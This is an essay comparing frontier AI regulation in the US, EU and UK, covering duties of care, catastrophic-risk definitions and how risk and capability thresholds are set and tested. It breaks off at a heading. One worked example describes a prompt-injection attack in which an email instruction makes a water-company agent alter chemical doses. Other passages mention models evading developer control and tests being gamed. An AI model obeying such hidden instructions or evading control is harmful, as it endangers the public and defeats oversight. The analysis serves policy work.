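In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have gone further than any American law on frontier AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations. Its list of "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person, and other harms of comparable gravity.

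Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its duty of care was therefore close to the one in negligence law.

The bill also listed factors for courts to consider in judging that care: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer whose plan was as good as other developers' plans could still have lost, as the tug owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

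Much of the argument was about whether to enforce the law before or after harm occurs. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a letter attributed to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The letter argued that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out the best safety practices, so the law should hold companies responsible for catastrophes they actually caused. This objection is reasonable against a regulator that dictates techniques, but less convincing against a general duty of reasonable care, because such a duty changes as practice improves and because a penalty after a catastrophe cannot help the people it killed.

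As a compromise, the final text applied the duties before release but reserved the largest penalties for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, these penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. He criticised the bill's choice of which models to cover more than its duty of care.

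### "Foreseeable and material"

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It also uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. The law's most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. It must also involve the model doing one of these things:

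- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that is large only when many incidents are added together. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds that each cost the victim $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the limit. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

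"Foreseeable" lacks the word "reasonably", but a Californian court would probably read it in, since courts have no other familiar way to decide what someone should have foreseen. "Material" presumably excludes risks too small to matter. The law sets a numerical threshold for the size of the disaster, at more than 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage, but none for its probability, even though most disagreements about losses on this scale are about how probable they are.

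The consequences are also much milder than under SB 1047. SB 53 contains no general duty to prevent catastrophic risks and does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Its definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a large developer must cover in its safety framework and other disclosures. The framework is a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish required documents, misleads people about catastrophic risk or does not follow its own framework.

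The law defines catastrophic risk by what is foreseeable, but its penalties mostly depend on what developers publish and whether they follow it. Suppose a developer publishes a framework with a superficial method for finding risks, follows it exactly and misses a danger that a careful company would have found. The attorney general could argue that the framework did not meet the law's requirements, but would find it much harder to show that missing the danger was itself a violation.

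New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and aligned the definition of catastrophic risk with California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

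Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which uses matching terms and adds outside audits. Anthropic supported all three laws, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation".

### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026 three US senators were negotiating a federal bill that would have come closer to SB 1047. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. The bill's text had not been published when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised its terms, which are known only from aides, lobbyists and others close to the talks who spoke to Reuters. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their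 products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

The commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report on the news site Ya Libnan. This would reverse the burden of proof in negligence, because the company would have to show it had been careful before anyone had suffered harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

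The reports also do not make clear whether the duty would cover foreseeable risks or only known ones. Reuters' first report, on 11 September, described a duty to mitigate known major risks. If the final text said "known", a developer would have no duty to prevent a danger it had never looked for, even if it should have known about it.

Nobody was publicly known to have introduced the bill by early December, though supporters had expected quick progress. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. This suggests that he had stopped expecting a law from the current one.

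### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk", in Politico's words, which Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

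The figures match those in SB 53, but Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government can stop a model, while the California law uses them to help determine what a company must plan for and disclose. Mother Jones objected that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that AI-powered fraud would not count at all. Both points are correct, although a bill about catastrophes needs a minimum level of harm, and other laws deal with fraud.

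The requirement that the risk be imminent is a bigger obstacle than the figures. Before release, most of the danger from a model depends on what a stranger will do with it, perhaps months later. A regulator could have excellent evidence that a model would help people make biological weapons and still be unable to show that anyone was about to make one. If "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, "foreseeable" adds almost nothing, because someone can usually foresee a disaster that is about to happen. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading developers have disclosed so far caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A court would therefore have no comparable case for judging whether such a disaster was near.

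The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and to do so it would have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

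There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can ban a product when an official thinks it dangerous can also punish a company it dislikes. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". This concern supports independent review, which the Senate proposal also allowed, but it doesn't justify having the judge weigh only one side's harm or requiring the risk to be imminent.

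The draft would also override California's, New York's and Illinois' laws on frontier AI, and Hashim writes that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not contain everything the company would ultimately like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

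Anthropic's other proposals set a lower bar. The framework it published in June would have let an agency block models that posed an "unacceptable risk", as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, including risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and power for the government to block models it deems unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also wants companies that follow the new rules to remain liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, as the Greek site InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Of the three proposals, only the October draft is written in statutory language.

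### Where Congress stood in December 2026

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill also requires the risk to be imminent, but the secretary would make that finding without first having to persuade a judge. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte.

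None of these proposals had become law by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state law. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January, but President Trump has resisted new rules for AI. Lau and colleagues report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

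| Law or proposal | Harms that count | When it applies | Who judges | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Before sale and throughout use | The provider, then usually a national authority | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks, with no minimum number of victims | From development onwards | The provider, then the Commission | The same fine, or withdrawal of the model |
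| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Before release, with the largest penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | A court, if the attorney general sues | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Before release, but mainly as a duty to plan and disclose | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
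| Senate proposal | Catastrophic risks, not publicly defined | Before release | The government, subject to challenge in court | A blocked release; no other penalty reported |
| Anthropic's draft | SB 53's figures, three causes, and the risk must be imminent | Before release or during use | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. | An order blocking release or use |

### One risk under three wordings

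Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 1 February an outside researcher with early access reports an attack that the developer had not tested for. When the model runs as an agent at a water company, an instruction hidden in an ordinary email can make it change the amount of chemicals in the water. The attack worked in 3 of her 200 attempts on a simulated plant, and she estimates that the same attack on a real plant could seriously injure 300 people.

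Under the EU's rules, a developer that had signed the Code would already have had to assess cyber offence, even without a report. AI agents are well known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions of this kind, so the Commission could say that a careful search would have found the problem. The developer would now have to write a scenario for it, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk was acceptable before it released the model. If it ignored the report, the Commission would have good evidence of at least negligence. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

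In California, the first question is whether this is a catastrophic risk. Three hundred serious injuries are well above the limit, and the developer can foresee the attack now that someone has demonstrated it. The developer might argue that a 1.5 per cent success rate in a simulation is not material, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 78 per cent. It is also debatable whether the model would be carrying out a cyberattack, evading its user's control or merely following a bad instruction.

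Even if California won all these arguments, SB 53 alone would not stop the release. The developer would have to follow its own framework and disclose its assessment honestly. If the framework did not require a delay, the developer could release the model on 1 March with the problem unfixed. It would risk a penalty of up to $1 million if it told the public that it had found no catastrophic risk. If the researcher had estimated 40 injuries and little property damage, the risk would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. This would be true even if the same attack would work at ten other water companies, unless all the attacks counted as a single incident.

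The test under the Senate proposal would be whether the developer had taken reasonable steps. One step that would impose little burden is to make the agent get a person's approval before it changes any chemical setting. Under Hand's formula, the developer would almost certainly have to do this, given the size of the possible harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that the fix worked and send auditors to repeat the researcher's test, and the government might block the release if the developer refused to act. The researcher's report also makes the risk known, so the developer would have to act even if the final text covered only known risks. If she had not reported the risk, a duty limited to known risks would have let the developer release the model without checking for it, but a duty covering foreseeable risks probably would not have.

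## What a performance threshold is and who sets it

Before a law can require developers to reach a level of safety, someone has to decide what to measure and how much is enough. Lawmakers and developers use "threshold" for limits on several different things, including the size of a training run and the number of deaths a society will tolerate, and a figure that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

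### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, determines which models a law covers. It is convenient because a developer can forecast a model's training compute before training begins, but compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

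A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", such as by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI can still release such a model, but with extra protections.

Companies set these thresholds at different levels, and some omit them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards that its framework required. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.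 An earlier version had put off defining one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

A safeguard standard specifies how well the protections must work. It might limit the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, or the share of banned users who open a new account. Anterola and colleagues propose a standard for access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They calculate that access controls would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be if the developer sold access to the general public. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains such a figure.

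A risk threshold limits the harm itself, by stating how likely and how severe it may be. Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold under which a model must not raise the probability that criminals will cause a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. SB 53 has no risk threshold, because it sets no limit on probability.

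A legal duty to meet a performance threshold would normally use a capability threshold or a safeguard standard, because people can test a model and its protections directly. Whether a model meets a risk threshold also depends on outside factors, including how many criminals would use the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

### Numbers and open phrases

A law can state the required level as a number or describe it in general terms. The "appropriate levels" of Article 28b never became law, but Article 15 of the final AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", where robustness means coping with errors and unexpected conditions. Providers must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage work on benchmarks, but the article sets no numerical minimum. This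 is reasonable, since no single accuracy figure could suit both software that ranks job applicants and software that controls a gas supply.

But nobody can be sure whether a provider has complied until a regulator or a court settles what the phrase means. Developers have trouble even with phrases they wrote themselves. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns models that could "significantly help" expert-backed groups make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than any past catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic accepted, in the document it published with Claude Opus 4.7, that many existing models already gave such help on a very literal reading. Anthropic argued that this reading did not match the risks its policy addressed, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be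 right about the risk, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can decide what the wording means after seeing the test results.

A numerical threshold avoids this problem, but it must be specified in detail. Anterola and colleagues propose that every developer should add safeguards once a model completes the simulated network attack at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). They prefer this to a success rate of, say, 5 per cent, because no model had completed the attack before 2026 and any other figure would need its own justification. To keep the result from depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero.

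This precaution does not work. With the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, because a model that could never complete the attack would not have completed it once. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues say that testers must fix the number in advance. A law would also have to fix it, because otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by running fewer attempts.

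### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure of a performance-based code happened in New Zealand house building. The political scientist Peter May describes it in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003). In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that set out what a building had to achieve. Outer walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. Builders could follow an approved design or satisfy an inspector that another design would work as well. The government hoped the code would make building cheaper and encourage new methods.

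Many builders used this freedom to put up houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame and no eaves to keep rain off the walls. From the mid-1990s many also built the frames from untreated timber. When water got behind the cladding it could not drain or dry out, and the timber rotted. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

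"Undue dampness" gave inspectors nothing to measure during an inspection, and a leak could take years to show. The code did contain some numbers, such as a minimum life of 15 years for most cladding, but nobody can tell how long a new wall will last by looking at it. Local councils and private certifiers, who competed for builders' business, often approved new cladding systems on little evidence. May attributed these problems to New Zealand giving builders flexibility without making anyone properly accountable for the results. In 2004 Parliament passed a new Building Act with stricter controls on inspectors and builders.

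Article 15 similarly combines a vague performance level with weak checking, because the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale. A regulator of frontier models would also get less feedback than a building inspector, who can eventually see from rotten walls that the code has failed. Poor safeguards against weapons-making may go unnoticed until somebody uses the model to make a weapon.

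### Choosing an acceptable level of risk

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries usually choose a risk threshold by copying another industry, weighing costs against benefits, or looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Most seem to have copied another industry, which may be why many cap an individual's risk of death at the same level, one in a million per year.

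Limits on accidents that kill many people vary far more. For an accident that kills 1,000, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A government that wanted to copy a limit for AI could therefore find precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

Part of the variation comes from how much worse regulators consider a large accident than several small ones. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the annual probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is

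1 in 100,000, divided by N²

Under this limit, an accident that kills 10 people can have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people at most 1 in a billion. An accident that kills 100 times as many people must therefore be 10,000 times less likely. A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would require it to be only 100 times less likely.

The regulator must also decide which harms to add together. The US used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards, such as falling debris, to 30 in a million. It then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. If an AI regulator set a separate limit for each danger and did not lower the limits as the list grew, it would accept more total risk each time it added a danger.

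The period a threshold covers also matters. Twelve months would suit a company's planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so an annual limit could miss harm that a model's release led to.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they recommend limiting the increase that the model causes. The increase should be an absolute number rather than a percentage, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the starting point for measuring the increase is harder. If it includes the models that competitors already sell, a dangerous new model may add almost nothing to the risk, and every developer could justify its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

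### From a risk threshold to a limit on a model

Koessler and colleagues derive a capability threshold in three steps. The regulator or developer sets a risk threshold, models how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and then finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a more detailed procedure for estimating the risk. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark scores, judge how a given score would change each quantity, and combine the results.

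An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual probability of a cyberattack on a hospital that kills more than 50 people. Analysts estimate that 200 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year. Without AI, 5 per cent of them get into the hospital's network, 2 per cent of those reach the equipment that keeps patients alive, and 1 per cent of those do lasting damage before the staff can respond. The chance that any one attempt succeeds is

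0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00001

With 200 attempts, the annual probability of a successful attack is about 0.002, or 1 in 500. Under the risk threshold, a model may raise this to 0.003. If the model helps only with the first stage, the share of groups that get into the network can rise from 5 per cent to 7.5 per cent, which is the capability threshold. The developer could test for it by having hackers of similar skill attack a realistic copy of a hospital network with the model's help.

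If 30 per cent of them got in, the annual probability of a successful attack would rise by 0.01 to 0.012, and that increase would be ten times the limit. The developer could still release the model if its safeguards prevented at least 90 per cent of the groups from getting useful help, so the calculation also produces a safeguard standard.

The result depends heavily on the number of groups, which nobody knows.

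| Groups that try each year | Largest share that may get into the network with the model's help |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 per cent |
| 200 | 7.5 per cent |
| 2,000 | 5.25 per cent |

The accepted risk is the same in every row. With 20 groups, the developer could release the model without any safeguards. With 2,000 groups, a rise from 5 per cent to 5.25 per cent would use up the whole allowance. A trial would need more than 200,000 hackers to detect a rise that small by the usual statistical standards.

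A model could also exceed the risk threshold without improving anyone's chance of success. If it saved each group so much work that the 200 attempts became 400, it would add 0.002 to the annual probability, twice the limit, but a test of hacking skill would show no change. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, existing risk models suggest that AI increases the danger in some scenarios by giving attackers new abilities, and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

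### Estimates for a real model

Anterola and colleagues carried out a calculation of this kind for cybercrime, using published data where they could find any. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average loss from a success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all the types of attack:

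added harm = sum of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To reduce that added cost to $1 billion, access controls would have to cut attackers' effective use to 1/67.9 of the public level, which gives their figure of about 1.5 per cent.

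That figure is imprecise because every result scales with the estimate of $500 billion, which has a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted level of use would be about 7.4 per cent at the lower end of that interval and about 0.7 per cent at the upper end. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the other inputs themselves, including the effect of each kind of access control.

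The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, and Anterola and colleagues believe that defenders already use AI effectively against these. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion a year would remain. The only result Anterola and colleagues defend strongly is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year.

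The paper takes its $1 billion figure from SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, and uses it as a rough limit on the total damage from all incidents in a year. The paper acknowledges that most of its total comes from small crimes, so a model could exceed the limit many times over without making a catastrophe, as California defines one, any more likely.

They also say that their capability threshold, the first completed attack on the simulated network, would stand even if the dollar figures changed. It is based on the observation that models had begun to do something they could not do before, which is a reasonable ground for concern but not a derivation from an accepted level of risk. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set any quantitative threshold. Most available tests cover information and planning but barely measure the materials and practical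 skill that making and spreading a biological agent also takes.

Other researchers fill the gaps with expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Language models stood in for some of the experts. This makes many scenarios easy to cover, but Anterola and colleagues note that human experts had estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios they examined.

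Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they would have developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, set partly with the help of a risk threshold. They still see advantages in stating a risk threshold. A company that has set its limit in advance cannot decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare the dangers from hacking and biology and divide its safety budget accordingly.

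Their main worry about incentives is that a fixed limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest asking different experts about each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one expert to steer the total toward a convenient answer. The developer would still choose the experts, though, unless a regulator did.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has developers set their own thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It can define them by what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how much risk it is estimated to pose, or some other measure, so the Code allows both capability thresholds and risk thresholds. The signatory must also describe the protections for each tier and forecast when its models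 will pass the highest tier they have reached.

In a template for developers based on a draft of the Code, METR gives an example of a possible tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it can autonomously carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication. METR calls this tier unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures", so a developer could still release a model that had reached it with adequate protections in place.

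A signatory must then apply its tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that appear after the assessment, testers who failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and people who get round the safeguards. In the hospital example, a developer with a limit of 7.5 per cent might add safeguards once its testers measured 6 per cent. The Code requires a suitable margin but does not give a figure.

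If the signatory finds that a risk is unacceptable, or soon may be, it must act, for example by restricting the model's use, strengthening its safeguards or withdrawing it from the market. It must judge the risks together as well as one by one, because several risks that are each just below the limit can be unacceptable in combination.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must define the limit in advance and so cannot adjust it just before a release. This constrains developers, but one that plans ahead can avoid it. A signatory may revise its framework between models, as long as it records what it changed and why, and gives the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office would see a company loosening its limits, but there is no common figure it could hold the company to.

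### The dispute over who sets the level

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and others that seldom campaign together. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also wanted states to remain free to set stricter standards. The letter does not propose a threshold or an agency to set one.

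On 18 November the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*. According to a summary by SCL, the UK's Society for Computers and Law, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The committee found ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards. The first listed was that unacceptable harms and risk thresholds had not been defined.

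Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits and could pause dangerous training, delay a release or ban it.

Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at OpenAI, told the committee in October that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough in alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He presented this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and it does show that the company will hold back a model to its own disadvantage. But "enough" is no more precise than "appropriate", and an outsider could not use it to judge OpenAI's next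 model or to say whether a competitor should have stopped at the same point.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from a panel of four experts on the same day as the committee's report. Their central proposal, according to Random Length News, was that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests of whether they comply. This went further than Newsom's executive order in September. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one option in that order was to check developers' safety documents against standards that an independent verifier considered adequate, which would have left private auditors to choose the level.

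Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that the panel wants California's standards to refer to national and international ones. The state would then not have to write every standard itself. The panel also proposed letting the state cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI, which would limit what a company does in its own laboratories regardless of how its models scored on tests. The panel considered only catastrophic risk and left out harms such as discrimination and damage to children's mental health.

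In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Google argued against fixing thresholds in law. Its paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, objected to compute thresholds because better training methods can produce the same performance with less computation, and because two models trained with equal computation can differ greatly in safety. Google preferred tests of what a model does, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But it wanted the law to state only the aim and leave the tests and thresholds to voluntary codes or similar expert forums, arguing that any measure of capability written into the Act would already have been out of date.

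This argument about timing is strong. Anterola and colleagues rejected a well-known hacking benchmark because the best models now score about 93 per cent on it, so a threshold based on it would no longer separate the most dangerous models from the rest. A parliament could not amend a statute every time this happened. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a compromise in which a narrow law on frontier AI delegates technical decisions, including those about thresholds. Delegation answers Google's objection while keeping the limits mandatory.

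The comparison with crash tests weakens Google's conclusion. The US government, not carmakers, specifies the test and the legal limit on the dummy's head-injury score, and it can compare those scores with people's injuries in real crashes. If AI tests should resemble crash tests, a public authority should set the passing threshold.

Koessler and colleagues also favour regulators, for reasons of legitimacy and incentives. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while patients and hospitals would bear most of the loss from an attack the model made possible, so the developer is likely to accept more risk than they would. But neither side has all the information, since developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them and which targets are vulnerable.

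Standards bodies could settle how to measure performance, for example how many attempts a model gets at a test and with what budget. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. But technical expertise does not qualify anyone to decide how many deaths a society should risk for the benefits of a model. The Commons committee's position, that elected ministers should decide this, is the most defensible one.

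The committee's division of labour still gives the technical staff a great deal of power. In the hospital example, reducing the estimated number of criminal groups from 200 to 20 raises the permitted success rate from 7.5 per cent to 30 per cent, although the minister's risk threshold is unchanged. Whoever supplies that estimate largely decides which models a developer may release. Ministers would therefore have to publish the assumptions as well as the threshold, and let outsiders dispute them. The committee asks for something similar, saying that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what evidence the limits are based on and how to challenge them.

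## Whether present tests can support a legal threshold

A regulator that blocks a model because of its score may have to defend the test in court. American carmakers won such a case in 1972. Federal law required vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms" (quoted by the Sixth Circuit in *Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation*). One crash standard specified a test dummy, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* the same court struck down that part because the dummy was not objective.

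Rhule, in a paper from the agency that wrote the standard, explains that an "objective" test in that case had to give identical results when repeated under the same conditions. The equipment also had to be demonstrably accurate, and compliance had to depend on instrument readings rather than opinion. The agency wrote new specifications for its test dummies in 1973.

The ruling is a good guide to what a developer's lawyers would attack, although it does not bind AI regulators. An AI test with legal consequences would have to give the same result whoever runs it, and it would have to measure the harm that lawmakers care about or something closely tied to it. The result would have to hold outside the laboratory, where millions of people use the model in ways no tester tried. The test would also have to resist gaming, meaning anything that improves the score without reducing the danger.

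### Broken questions

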